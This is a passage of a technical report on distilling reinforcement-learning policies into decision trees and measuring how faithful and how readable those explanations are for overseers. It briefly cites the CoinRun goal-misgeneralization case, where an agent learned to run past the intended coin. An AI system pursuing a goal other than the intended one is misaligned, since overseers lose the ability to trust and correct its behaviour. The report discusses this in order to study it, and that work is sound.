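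In the table, the total loss of value equals the shortfall in return. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama prove that the two are always equal when the losses are summed over the states that the surrogate visits. They can differ when the losses are summed over the states that the policy visits, which here are squares 0 to −98. The policy could undo one step to the right from any of these squares, so "always right" loses no value on them. That would be true even if square 99 gave no reward and "always right" had a return of zero.

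The same problem turns up in experiments. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, fitted cart-pole trees to states from the network's own runs, with a maximum return of 200:

| Tree size | Fitted to plain disagreement | Fitted to loss of value | Fitted to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nodes | 175.7 | 17.8 | 175.7 |
| 7 nodes | 167.8 | 112.5 | 194.0 |
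| 31 nodes | 190.0 | 199.2 | 194.7 |

A small tree soon reaches states the network never visited, where nobody has estimated the value of its actions. The mixed measure adds a fixed penalty for each disagreement to the loss of value. Li and colleagues tried five penalties and kept the one with the best return, which makes the results in the last column look slightly better than they should. Still, loss of value alone looks like a poor guide for the very small trees that people most want to read.

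### Good players that explain badly

Of the two Atari surrogates described earlier from *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, one played poorly with 82.9% fidelity and the other played well with 54.7%. They came from different games and networks, so comparing them does not show that fidelity and quality of play rank the same pair in opposite orders.

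The follow-up by Qian and colleagues does show this, for a single lunar lander network. A tree matched the network in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression, a formula that gives each action a probability, matched the network in 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of its return.

The RoadRunner surrogate, a decision tree, played better than its network even though it chose the same action in only 54.7% of states. That is still far above chance, since the game has 18 actions and random guessing would match in about one state in 18. Many of the mismatches presumably fell in states where several actions work equally well. In others, the network's own choice must have been poor, and the tree did better by choosing differently.

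Those gains make the tree a bad explanation. If the network runs into an obstacle that the tree avoids, someone who reads the tree will conclude that the system avoids the obstacle, and may approve the system on that basis. The more a surrogate outperforms the original policy, the more of the policy's serious mistakes it leaves out, and an overseer needs to know about those mistakes.

Loss of value has the same defect. When the surrogate's action is better than the policy's, *Q*(*s*, σ(*s*)) is larger than *V*(*s*), so the penalty is negative and mispredicting the policy improves the surrogate's score. Using the absolute value, |*V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, σ(*s*))|, prevents this, because an action that would gain 10 then counts as much as one that would lose 10.

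Fidelity should be the main measure of an explanation and return a secondary one, because policies with equal returns can behave differently. On Pong, Li and colleagues produced trees that scored about as well as VIPER's but visited states much more like the network's (a discrepancy of 0.09 against 0.34, where 0 means identical). Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity the secondary one, which is right for a surrogate that will replace the network.

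A high fidelity score can also be uninformative. Two of the Atari networks that Qian and colleagues trained took the same action in every recorded state, so any surrogate matched them perfectly. A fidelity score therefore needs a baseline, such as the score for always predicting the policy's most common action.

### Which states to average over

A hypothetical warehouse vehicle makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them with a person in its path. Its policy brakes in those 100 states and drives on in the other 9,900. One surrogate always drives on. Another brakes in the same 100 states, but also in 495 of the others.

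| States in the average | Fidelity of "always drive on" | Fidelity of the cautious surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 99% | 95% |
| Ordinary and critical states, each group counting half | 50% | 97.5% |
| The 100 with a person in the path | 0% | 100% |

The first surrogate has 99% fidelity but is wrong every time a person is in danger. It would pass many spot checks, because a random sample of 100 decisions has a 37% chance of containing no critical state. If each critical state counts as much as *w* ordinary ones, the first surrogate has a total penalty of 100*w* and the second, cautious surrogate has 495. The second is better when *w* exceeds 4.95.

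**States the policy visits** are the right choice for estimating how often the explanation will mislead someone in normal operation. But Lopez-Miguel and colleagues note that runs pass through some regions, such as those near the start, far more often than others. They group the recorded states into clusters, pick clusters at random with equal probability, and add a little noise to each chosen cluster's centre. The resulting sample covers rare situations better, but it can no longer be used to estimate the error rate in normal operation.

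The **states the surrogate visits** matter if somebody is going to run it, because a low error rate on the policy's states then guarantees little. In a bound that Li and colleagues cite, if the loss at each step is at most 1, a surrogate that disagrees with the policy in a fraction ε of the policy's states can lose up to *T*²ε over *T* steps. For a 500-step cart-pole run with 1% disagreement, that is 2,500, five times the total reward available. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 50 would require disagreement in at most one state in 5,000.

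**Rare and unfamiliar states** matter because incidents often begin when something pushes a system outside its usual conditions. Records of ordinary runs contain few or none of these states, so someone has to create them by disturbing the system. One can still query the policy in these states, and its outputs are facts about the system even when they are poor.

**A set chosen by the overseer** can include situations that have never come up, such as a child running out from behind a shelf, but it contains only what the overseer thought of. The results for this set should be reported alongside the fidelity in normal operation, because averaging the two hides both.

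### Finding critical states

An overseer who cannot list the critical states by hand needs a way to find them. *Drowning in Routine* (2026), which studies the training of multi-turn agents, defines a state as routine if the return has the same distribution whichever action the policy might take there, and as critical otherwise. This definition works only for policies that act partly at random. If a policy always takes the same action in a given state, there are no other actions to compare, so all its states count as routine.

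Most methods instead score each state by how much the choice of action matters. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a common score, the highest *Q* in a state minus the lowest. VIPER uses a similar score, *V*(*s*) minus the lowest *Q*, and samples training states in proportion to it, so that the tree first learns the decisions where a wrong action can lose the most reward.

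This weight can mislead, as it does in the row of squares. Stepping down on a square without a prize ends the run with nothing, so the worst action loses 300 on almost every square, and the weights barely distinguish the square with the prize from the rest. Weighted disagreement again ranks the surrogates in the wrong order, with 300 for "always left" and 29,700 for "always right". This happens because the weight reflects the worst available action, which neither surrogate takes. The measure that Li and colleagues use avoids this by counting the loss from the action that the surrogate does take.

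For networks that output only action probabilities and no *Q*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama use the logarithm of each probability as *Q*, so a state counts as critical when the policy strongly prefers one action. *CARL* (2025), a training method for language-model agents, instead treats a state as critical when the policy is unsure. If two actions have probabilities of 50% each, the log-probability score is zero and *CARL*'s is at its maximum, while at 99.9% and 0.1% the log-probability score is high and *CARL*'s is nearly zero. *CARL* reports that uncertainty correlated with importance in its agents, but a cart-pole policy may be most certain just when the pole is about to fall, so confidence alone cannot determine which states matter.

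Experiments can. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the true criticality of a moment as the expected drop in reward if the system takes *n* random actions in a row and then resumes its policy. To estimate it:

1. Run the policy up to the chosen moment and save the state.
2. Let the policy continue, and record the reward.
3. Return to the saved state, take *n* random actions, let the policy finish, and record the reward.
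4. Repeat the third step many times and subtract the average from the reward in the second step.

Measuring true criticality needs a simulator and is usually too slow to do live. Grushin and colleagues therefore measure how well a quick score predicts it, and convert the score into a safety margin, which is the number of random actions the system can probably take before losing more than a set amount. In the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of one agent's losses occurred in the 5% of moments with the smallest margins, so an overseer with time to examine one state in twenty would do well to start with those.

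Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, adapt a method that programmers use to locate bugs. They run the policy many times, replacing its action with a default, such as repeating the previous action, in a random selection of states. The user can choose any condition for marking each run as a success or a failure. A state ranks highly if runs tend to succeed when the policy's own action is kept there and fail when the default replaces it. The method doesn't need *Q*-values or access to the network's internals. Because replacing actions can lead the system into unusual states, the method also ranks states that the policy rarely encounters.

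To test the ranking, Pouget and colleagues kept the policy's actions in the top-ranked states and used the default everywhere else. On cart-pole, keeping 31% of the states recovered 90% of the original performance, whereas a random ranking needed 65%. Ranking states by how often the policy visits them required keeping many more of the policy's decisions than their method did. The cart's pole is upright most of the time, but the decisions that matter come when it is close to falling. In 6 of 23 Atari games, the method never reached 90% of the original performance, partly because there were too many distinct states to try.

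Pouget and colleagues suggest using the ranking to decide where an approximation has to be most accurate, but lower-ranked states should be checked too. In their comparison of a good cart-pole policy with a poor one, the two agreed on 80% of actions in the top tenth of states. An explanation that is accurate only in those states might therefore fit either policy.

### Whose view of importance

*Q*-values come from the policy's training, so weights based on them inherit any mistakes in what the policy learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies agents in CoinRun, a game where the intended goal is to reach a coin. The part of the agent that estimates value had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall at the end of the level. The part that chooses actions had instead learned to keep moving right, even past the wall. Loss of value computed from those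 estimates would therefore be small or zero when the agent missed the coin.

Learned values can also exaggerate a danger. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* describes a 2019 experiment with a game-playing agent whose *Q*-values reflected a "paranoia" about being punished for attacking its own side. A weighting based on those values would direct readers to states where the danger was imaginary.

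Even accurate values may not identify the states a person wants explained. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* applied the highest-minus-lowest score to a small version of Pac-Man, and the highest-scoring states were those where the character was right next to a piece of food. Whether the character eats the food or turns away makes a large difference to the return, but nobody needs an explanation of why it eats.

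The objection covers two faults. If the estimates of reward are wrong, measuring the real drop in reward corrects them, as Grushin and colleagues do. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses random actions for this test, rather than the policy's second choices, because the policy is "potentially unaware of its own failings". But if the reward leaves out something the overseer cares about, even a perfect measurement of the reward will miss it. For example, a delivery robot with no penalty for frightening pedestrians has no critical states near pedestrians unless it hits one. The method of Pouget and colleagues can handle this because it lets the user define success, for example as never passing within a metre of anyone.

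The policy's own list of critical states is still useful, because an overseer can compare it with their own list. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) tested showing people such lists and found it a promising way to reveal whether a policy deserves trust. The paper leaves open what to do about a policy that performs well but whose critical states look wrong. It tentatively suggests not trusting such a policy, because it will probably fail in some situations outside its training.

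## Measuring how hard an explanation is to read

The fidelity curve relates an explanation's error to its size. The usual ways of counting size can give different results for which of two explanations is shorter. All of these counts are substitutes for the time and effort a person needs to use the explanation correctly.

### Counting the parts

Consider two trees with 16 leaves each. In the balanced tree, every path has four questions. The lopsided tree is a chain in which each question either settles the action or leads to the next question, so its longest path has 15 questions. Suppose each question in the chain settles the action for half of the states that reach it.

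| Measure | Balanced tree | Lopsided tree |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 16 | 16 |
| Questions in the whole tree | 15 | 15 |
| Depth | 4 | 15 |
| Average questions per decision | 4 | 2 |
| Bits, in the code described below | 152 | 152 |
| Conditions, if each leaf becomes a separate rule | 64 | 135 |

The lopsided tree is nearly four times as deep as the balanced one, but its readers reach an action after half as many questions on average because the common cases come first.

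The bit counts come from a simple code for cart-pole trees. One bit marks each node as a question or a leaf. A question needs two more bits to pick one of the four inputs, and five for the threshold if each input has 32 levels. A leaf needs one more bit for the action. That makes 8 bits per question and 2 per leaf. With 1,024 levels for each input, the same trees would take 227 bits, though the reader would still have 15 questions to read. A length in bits therefore means little unless the author also states the code.

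Turning each leaf into a separate rule repeats the questions near the top of the tree many times. An ordered rule list avoids this repetition. The lopsided tree becomes 15 lines with one condition each, plus a default action. But line 12 applies only when none of the 11 lines above it applies, so a reader can't understand it without them. Anyone who counts rules should also count the conditions in each rule and say whether the order matters.

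Another measure is the number of distinct features, or inputs, that the explanation mentions. It matters most to someone who has to look up each value in a log. Like the number of rules, it doesn't count arithmetic, such as the squares and divisions in Dhebar and colleagues' one-rule formula for the cart.

Program size and inference time (how long a computer takes to produce one action) can be measured for trees, formulas and networks, but both also depend on how someone wrote the program.

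Counts like these take almost no effort to collect. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Their scheme covers seven qualities, including parsimony and fidelity. They still regard tests with people as the gold standard for whether an explanation helps anyone.

### Tracing one decision and grasping the whole

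In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through its calculations in a reasonable time. Lipton adds that simulatability can refer to either the size of the whole model or the computation behind a single prediction, and that these can differ greatly in a decision tree.

A balanced tree of depth 10 has 1,023 questions and 1,024 leaves. Tracing one decision involves 10 questions, which takes less than two minutes at ten seconds per question. Reading every question at that rate takes nearly three hours, and few people would still remember the first ones when they finished.

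So the same tree can suit someone investigating a single incident and be useless to someone who must approve the system. To confirm that a vehicle never drives on with a person in its path, the approver must check every leaf whose action is "drive on". Investigating an incident and approving the system take about equally long with a formula that adds up 20 weighted inputs, because every decision uses all 20 weights.

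Kohler and colleagues measure both kinds of effort without human readers. Their method has three steps:

1. Rewrite every policy as plain sequential code, with no loops, matrix operations or calls to outside libraries.
2. Measure the size of the program in bytes, as a stand-in for the effort of reading the whole policy.
3. Run the programs on the same computer and time each decision, as a stand-in for the effort of tracing one action.

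The rewriting makes different kinds of policy comparable. With a mathematics library, the cart-pole network described earlier fits on a few lines because it needs just three matrix multiplications. Written out in full, it has 4 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 2 = 4,480 multiplications of individual numbers. A four-leaf tree has three comparisons in both versions.

Running time has the same problem. Matrix libraries are so well optimised that they do thousands of multiplications almost at once, whereas a decision tree library may take longer to check the input format than to evaluate the tree. Without the rewriting, a network can therefore look as simple as a tree. Kohler and colleagues found that skipping this step changed how policy families ranked.

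They also report that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of studies with people. This is encouraging for comparing very different policies, such as a tree and a large network, but less so for comparing two trees of similar size, because a processor multiplies two decimals about as easily as it compares them, while a person finds multiplying harder. Naming an input "speed" rather than "feature 12" can also help a person, but it makes no difference to a processor.

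### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much time different kinds of complexity add. They ran six online experiments with 150 recruits each and analysed data from the 367 people who passed the practice questions. The explanations were sets of if-then rules about which foods or medicines suited invented aliens, so prior knowledge didn't help. Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check a suggested one, or say whether changing one input would change the answer.

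| Change | Extra seconds, foods | Extra seconds, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each line's output | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more recurring concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more appearance of each input condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Asking about a changed input instead of a prediction | 13.7 | 21.0 |

Each recurring concept, meaning a combination of conditions that appears in several places, took readers as long as five or six extra lines. A line count would not capture this. Repeating input conditions had no significant effect. The type of question mattered more than length, since going from two lines to ten added only eight or nine seconds.

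Lage and colleagues found that readers were 8 seconds faster with foods and 13 seconds faster with medicines when the conditions were written out inside the lines than when each concept had a name and a separate definition. They had expected the opposite. Length in bits can therefore be a misleading measure of reading difficulty, because a code that defines a combination once and then refers to it by name can save bits while making the explanation slower to use.

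Longer explanations did not significantly reduce accuracy. But participants were told to put accuracy before speed, and the study excluded people who struggled with the task. A supervisor with a deadline might make more mistakes instead of taking more time.

People can also take longer with an explanation without scrutinizing it more closely. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of AI advice to clinicians, participants averaged 36.0 seconds per case with no explanation and 43.1 seconds with text and images combined, but they spent no longer on cases where the explanation was wrong.

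*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a simple model helps people make decisions. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a formula. The formula had either two features or eight, and people either saw its weights or didn't. Every group saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so only the presentation differed.

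People who saw the two-feature formula with its weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though doing so would have improved their estimates. In the first experiment, showing the weights also made people worse at correcting the model's large errors on unusual apartments, such as those with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This difference nearly disappeared in a later experiment when a message pointed out the odd layouts, which suggests the weights had distracted people from them.

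People made the worst guesses about the model when they saw the eight-feature formula with its weights, worse than when they saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this only afterward, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons. Still, it means we can't assume a long explanation is at least as useful as none.

### Testing bits and distortion on people

These experiments count lines and features. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) tests whether the quantities from rate-distortion theory predict what readers experience.

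The researchers explained reward functions, which assign a value to each situation an AI system can be in. In the first domain, the situations were the 25 squares of a grid. They used the information bottleneck to generate each explanation, a coloured map that merged the squares into one to eight groups. One grid had rewards that decreased smoothly away from a single best square, and the other had random rewards. The second domain used colours instead of squares, with rewards that depended on how blue each colour was.

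Complexity here means the number of bits a group reveals about which square or colour the reader is looking at, so it is like bits per decision rather than the written length of the explanation. Distortion is the average squared error when someone predicts the reward from the group. Good groupings have low distortion for their complexity, so the two would normally vary together. To separate them, Sanneman and colleagues added poor groupings, such as vertical strips that ignored the rewards.

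Participants ranked features by importance and then chose the most rewarding path through a grid. They also rated their workload on six questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Fifty-one people completed the grid survey and 47 completed the colour survey, and the researchers analysed 45 responses from each. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare the order of two sets of scores and run from −1 to 1.

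| Reward function | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and path choice | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Smooth grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (*p* = 0.13) |
| Colours, smooth rewards | −0.47 | weak, not significant | 0.24 (*p* = 0.06) |
| Colours, stepped rewards | −0.40 | weak, not significant | 0.18 (*p* = 0.11) |

The evidence that distortion harms understanding is strong for feature ranking, where all four correlations have *p* below 0.001. The evidence on workload is weaker, since only the random grid gave a significant result by itself. But each participant saw two reward functions, so the researchers could pool the results and adjust for people who always report high workloads. In this analysis, workload rose significantly with complexity in both domains, by 33.5 points per bit in the grids and 39.4 in the colours. The separate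 tests were probably too small to detect the effect reliably.

At zero complexity, the fitted workload was 80 points in the grids and 156 in the colours. The difference is as large as the effect of two extra bits in the grids, though some of it may arise because different people took the two surveys. The grid participants saw the explanation on the same grid where they chose their path, while the colour participants had to carry information from one picture to another. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that this extra step also weakened the path results for colours. A designer might therefore reduce the workload as much by improving the layout as by shortening the explanation.

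A high correlation does not mean that people understood the reward function well. At zero distortion, the fitted feature-ranking score in the grids was only 0.35 out of 1, whereas the path score was close to its maximum. How well the same readers appear to understand the reward function can depend on the task the researcher gives them.

Someone can also fully understand what a system is rewarded for and still mispredict what its policy will do, as with the CoinRun agents that kept moving right. Sanneman and colleagues list policies among the things future studies could explain in the same way.

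### Two studies of policies

Qian and colleagues tested an explanation of a policy by giving 50 people a decision tree for MsPacman and four game states, and asking which action the tree would choose. They recorded the answers, the response times and a trust rating from 1 to 5. They conclude that the method preserves human comprehension and trust, but they report the results only in charts and don't give figures for accuracy or time in the text.

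The questions also don't seem to match the tree printed in the paper. They give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, while the worked example for the printed tree uses features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds of about 1, 2 and 20. The values fit the tree in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, the paper's 2025 predecessor. That earlier paper describes a similar four-question study with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning.

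To answer the second question with that older tree, a participant compares three features with their thresholds. Feature 12 is 6,892.5, below 14,173.3. Feature 4 is 765.0, below 2,304.7. Feature 2 is 6,187.5, below 6,694.6, which leads to action 7. Anyone who can compare numbers can do this without knowing anything about the game. The task tests whether people can trace one path, but because everyone used the same tree, the results can't be used to measure how effort grows with tree size.

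Another problem is that Qian and colleagues print their trees only down to depth three, for readability, but calculate fidelity and return from the full trees. A reader therefore sees a short explanation next to the scores of a longer one. Length and error have to come from the same tree for a point on the curve to describe an explanation that someone has read.

*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) varied the format of an explanation while keeping its content fixed. The policy was itself a tree of depth three that drove a simulated car on a highway, so the explanation matched it exactly. The 231 participants saw the explanation as a tree diagram, a paragraph, a simplified and indented text, or a program. They watched four short clips and predicted the car's next moves, first without the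 explanation and then with it.

People with the tree diagram correctly answered an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four prediction questions than people with either text. Yet participants rated the simplified text more useful than the diagram. They also rated the program harder to use than the other three formats, although it improved predictions more than the simplified text did. Asking people which explanation they prefer is therefore a poor way to find out which one they can use.

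All four formats have the same eight leaves and the same logic, so the number of leaves cannot explain the differences between them. Kohler and colleagues rewrite every policy as code. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means their method cannot measure the effect of layout, which was large in the four-format study.

### Larger trees and expert readers

The studies above used very small explanations, with at most ten lines in Lage and colleagues' study, eight groups in Sanneman and colleagues', and eight leaves in Tambwekar and Gombolay's. Their results don't apply directly to the engineer in the earlier example, who had to choose between trees with 16 and 64 leaves. Multiplying Lage and colleagues' one second per line by 64 would assume that lines don't get harder to read as an explanation gets longer.

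Most participants were also members of the public seeing the system for the first time, while people who oversee a system may spend months with it. Experience could make a large tree manageable, because an expert may recognise several conditions as one familiar situation. For example, a pilot would probably remember "descending fast, tilted left, still rotating" as one situation, while a layperson would have to remember three separate conditions.

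A longer tree can be easier to read than a shorter one if its features are more familiar. Qian and colleagues' trees for lunar lander test vertical speed and rotation, but their MsPacman trees test numbers that a network extracted from the screen and that have no stated meaning. An engineer might well prefer eight tests of speed and rotation to three tests of those numbers. Lage and colleagues cite earlier research in which people sometimes found larger models easier to interpret. Counts of leaves or bits are therefore safest for comparing explanations that have the same features, layout and intended readers.

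For a set of decision trees of different sizes, it makes sense to record each tree's total number of questions and average number per decision. It also makes sense to time a few intended readers on two or three of the sizes and count their mistakes, which matter as much as their speed. Suppose there are two actions and readers trace a 16-leaf tree correctly 90% of the time. If the tree has 95% fidelity and the two kinds of error are independent, readers predict the policy correctly in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of states. (The second term covers cases where a reader's mistake cancels the tree's.) A 64-leaf tree with 98% fidelity is closer to the policy, but if readers trace it correctly only 80% of the time, the share of states they predict correctly falls to about 79%.

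## Measuring the curve for decision trees

The engineer in the earlier example could choose among trees of 4, 16, 64 and 256 leaves because somebody had already fitted and scored them. For a real policy, this means repeating the distillation procedure from the start of the report at every size:

1. Choose the size limits, for example 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 leaves.
2. Record the states the policy meets and its most likely action in each.
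3. Fit one tree at each size limit.
4. Run each tree, add the policy's actions in the states it reaches, and refit at the same size. Repeat this several times and keep every version.
5. Pick the best version at each size, using separate validation episodes.
6. Score the chosen trees on fresh episodes.

The second step is easy to get wrong. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a network that reroutes power in a simulated grid and has 219 possible actions. For each state, they recorded three actions sampled from the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear with contradictory labels. A single tree with 199 nodes matched the network's most likely action in 78.3% of test states, but a forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes matched it in only 63.3%. Dmitruka and Freivalds think the forest blurred the contradictory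 labels together, while the small tree predicted the most common one. Recording the network's most likely action for each state avoids contradictory labels.

### Behaviour cloning, DAgger and VIPER

Three well-known methods are versions of this loop:

| Method | States in the data | Weight of each state |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Those the policy visits | Equal |
| DAgger | Those the policy visits, then those each new tree visits | Equal |
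| VIPER | The same as DAgger | *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*) |

**Behaviour cloning** stops after step 3, so a tree run for *T* steps can lose up to *T*²ε, the bound given earlier. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems produce losses of this order. They introduced **DAgger** (dataset aggregation), which adds step 4 and trains each new model on all the data collected so far.

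DAgger's guarantee limits the loss to about *u* × *T* × ε plus a constant, where ε is the error on the states from all the rounds and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the original policy takes over straight afterwards. In a 500-step cart-pole run with 1% disagreement, if the original policy can recover from any wrong push with a loss of 2, the total loss is at most about 10, compared with 2,500 under behaviour cloning's bound. But if a wrong push can drop the pole at the start, *u* is close to 500 and the limit is again about 2,500.

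**VIPER** deals with this by resampling the training set before each fit, using the weights described earlier, so that states where the worst action loses more return appear more often. Suppose the data contain 1,000 states, and the worst action loses 98 in 20 of them and 1 in the other 980. The 20 states are 2% of the original data but make up about two-thirds of the new training set, since 20 × 98 = 1,960 and 980 × 1 = 980.

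Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger on the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. They fitted trees with depth limits from 4 to 16 and looked for the smallest tree that reached each score:

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

VIPER's trees were 4, 27 and 10 times smaller, or roughly ten times overall. The guarantees for both methods assume a kind of learner that excludes tree fitting, so the evidence for trees is experimental. VIPER's advantage has limits. For a simulated running robot, its tree needed 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, while the network scored 4,189.

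All of these comparisons hold return fixed, not fidelity. A VIPER tree uses its leaves where mistakes reduce return the most, so it could well match the network less often in ordinary states than a DAgger tree of the same size. The tree should be fitted with the same state weights as the error to be plotted, which means equal weights if the plot will show plain disagreement.

An explanation may not need step 4. If people only read the tree while the network stays in control, the states that matter most are the ones the network visits, and behaviour cloning fits the tree to those. Adding states from the tree's runs can use up leaves on situations the network never reaches. But those runs are also an easy way to collect unfamiliar states, which an incident investigator may care about. A sensible compromise is to keep the two groups of states separate and report the error on each.

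Sampling is unnecessary when every state can be listed. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) explains a policy for deciding when a busy language-model service should lower the quality of its answers. The paper computes the best action and expected frequency for every state on a grid, then fits a tree with each state weighted by its frequency. This removes sampling noise from the fitting, but it requires a small problem with known dynamics.

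### Greedy trees and the best possible trees

The usual algorithm for fitting a tree, CART, is greedy. At the top of the tree it tries every input and threshold, keeps the question that best separates the actions, and then does the same for each of the two resulting groups of data. It never goes back to change an earlier question. This is fast, but it can miss questions that help only in combination, as in the earlier example with two yes-no facts.

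If a greedy tree with 16 leaves is wrong in 5% of states, the best 16-leaf tree is wrong in at most 5%. The greedy curve therefore bounds the best curve from above. It can show that 16 leaves are enough to meet a given error limit, but it can't show that 8 are too few, because a better search might find a more accurate 8-leaf tree.

Finding the best tree of a given size is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every problem, but recent algorithms can handle datasets with hundreds of thousands of examples. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) used one of these algorithms to compare greedy and optimal trees on 109 real datasets. The optimal trees were smaller and more accurate on average. With more data, greedy trees with a depth limit still missed the best tree, while those without one caught up in accuracy but stayed larger. These were ordinary classification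 problems, but copying a policy from a fixed set of states is also classification, with actions as the classes.

In a 1995 experiment that van der Linden and colleagues describe, greedy trees had almost the same average path length as the true trees, but their longest paths were about twice as long. Someone looking up a typical decision in a greedy tree may therefore have little extra to read, but someone who has to check every path has more.

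An optimal tree also helps estimate the lowest error achievable at its size. No tree of the same size does better on the states used for fitting, not even the one that would be best across all states. So, averaged over possible samples, its error on the fitting states is no higher than the lowest achievable error, and its error on fresh states is no lower. If an optimal 16-leaf tree is wrong in 3% of the fitting states and 4% of fresh ones, the lowest achievable error is probably about 3% to 4%. Both sets must be random samples from the same distribution, so this doesn't work with VIPER's reweighted data.

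### Optimal trees for the task, not for the policy

Most research on optimal trees for control looks for the tree with the highest return. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two problems. In the mapping problem, the aim is to find a tree that exactly reproduces a given policy. In the synthesis problem, only the task is given, and the aim is to find the best-performing tree up to a set depth.

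One example is a robot in a maze that slips into a neighbouring cell 10% of the time. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, and a tree that represents it exactly needs a depth of 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. It steers the robot away from a staircase-shaped corner but chooses poor actions there. The smaller tree is a good choice for someone building a robot, since it adds only half a step on average, but as an explanation of the 12.8-step policy it would be wrong about the corner.

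The difference between the problems can be large. For one model with 1.5 million states, Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced a tree from 236 questions to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. In another experiment, a standard solver returned an optimal policy that no tree of depth 5 could reproduce, although a tree of depth 2 could reproduce a different optimal policy for the same task. Two policies with the same return can therefore have very different fidelity curves.

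Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, measured how far VIPER falls short of the best possible return. Their method, OMDT, writes the task and the tree as one large set of equations and inequalities, and a solver searches for the tree with the highest return. They limited both methods to depth 3, or at most eight leaves. In these results, 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 that of the best policy of any size:

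| Task | VIPER | OMDT after two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 squares | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Exclusive-or | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT did at least as well as VIPER on 11 of 13 tasks, and on 7 it proved that no tree of depth 3 could do better. But it needs a complete list of states and transition probabilities, and tic-tac-toe, with 2,424 states, was too big for it to beat VIPER in two hours. *SPOT* (2025) aims to reduce the computation needed with a search that rules out whole groups of trees at once.

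In the frozen lake task, the character has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes, and the original policy often travels through the right-hand side of the map. VIPER used some of its eight leaves to copy what the policy does there. But the small tree never got that far when it ran, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. Vos and Verwer describe this as wasted capacity, which is correct for a tree that will replace the policy, but in a tree that explains the policy, those leaves are useful because they cover places where the policy goes. An OMDT curve measures how simple a good solution to the task can be, so a person explaining an existing network shouldn't use it as the network's fidelity curve.

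The same applies to DTPO, the later method Vos and Verwer used to train the four-leaf cart-pole tree described at the start. DTPO improves a tree by trial and error, so it doesn't need a list of states. In the best of six runs at each size, the trees got close to the highest return with 8 leaves on a small frozen lake, 16 on a pendulum, and somewhere between 64 and 128 on the cart whose pole starts hanging down.

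### A measured fidelity curve

Farooq and Iqbal (2026) report fidelity at several tree depths in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. Their networks control five simulated drones that must find three targets on a 20 × 20 grid while exchanging short coded messages. They fitted one tree per drone to 100,000 recorded decisions and tested the trees on 20,000 others.

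| Depth limit | Questions in the tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | not given | 91.2% |
| 12 | not given | 95.4% |
| 15 | about 1,800 | 97.9% |
| 20 | about 4,200 | 98.3% |

Going from depth 10 to depth 15 cuts the disagreement from 8.8% to 2.1%. Going on to depth 20 adds 2,400 questions and cuts it only to 1.7%. Fidelity at depth 15 varied by 1.2 percentage points either way over five repetitions, which is more than this 0.4-point gain, so the extra questions may not have improved fidelity at all.

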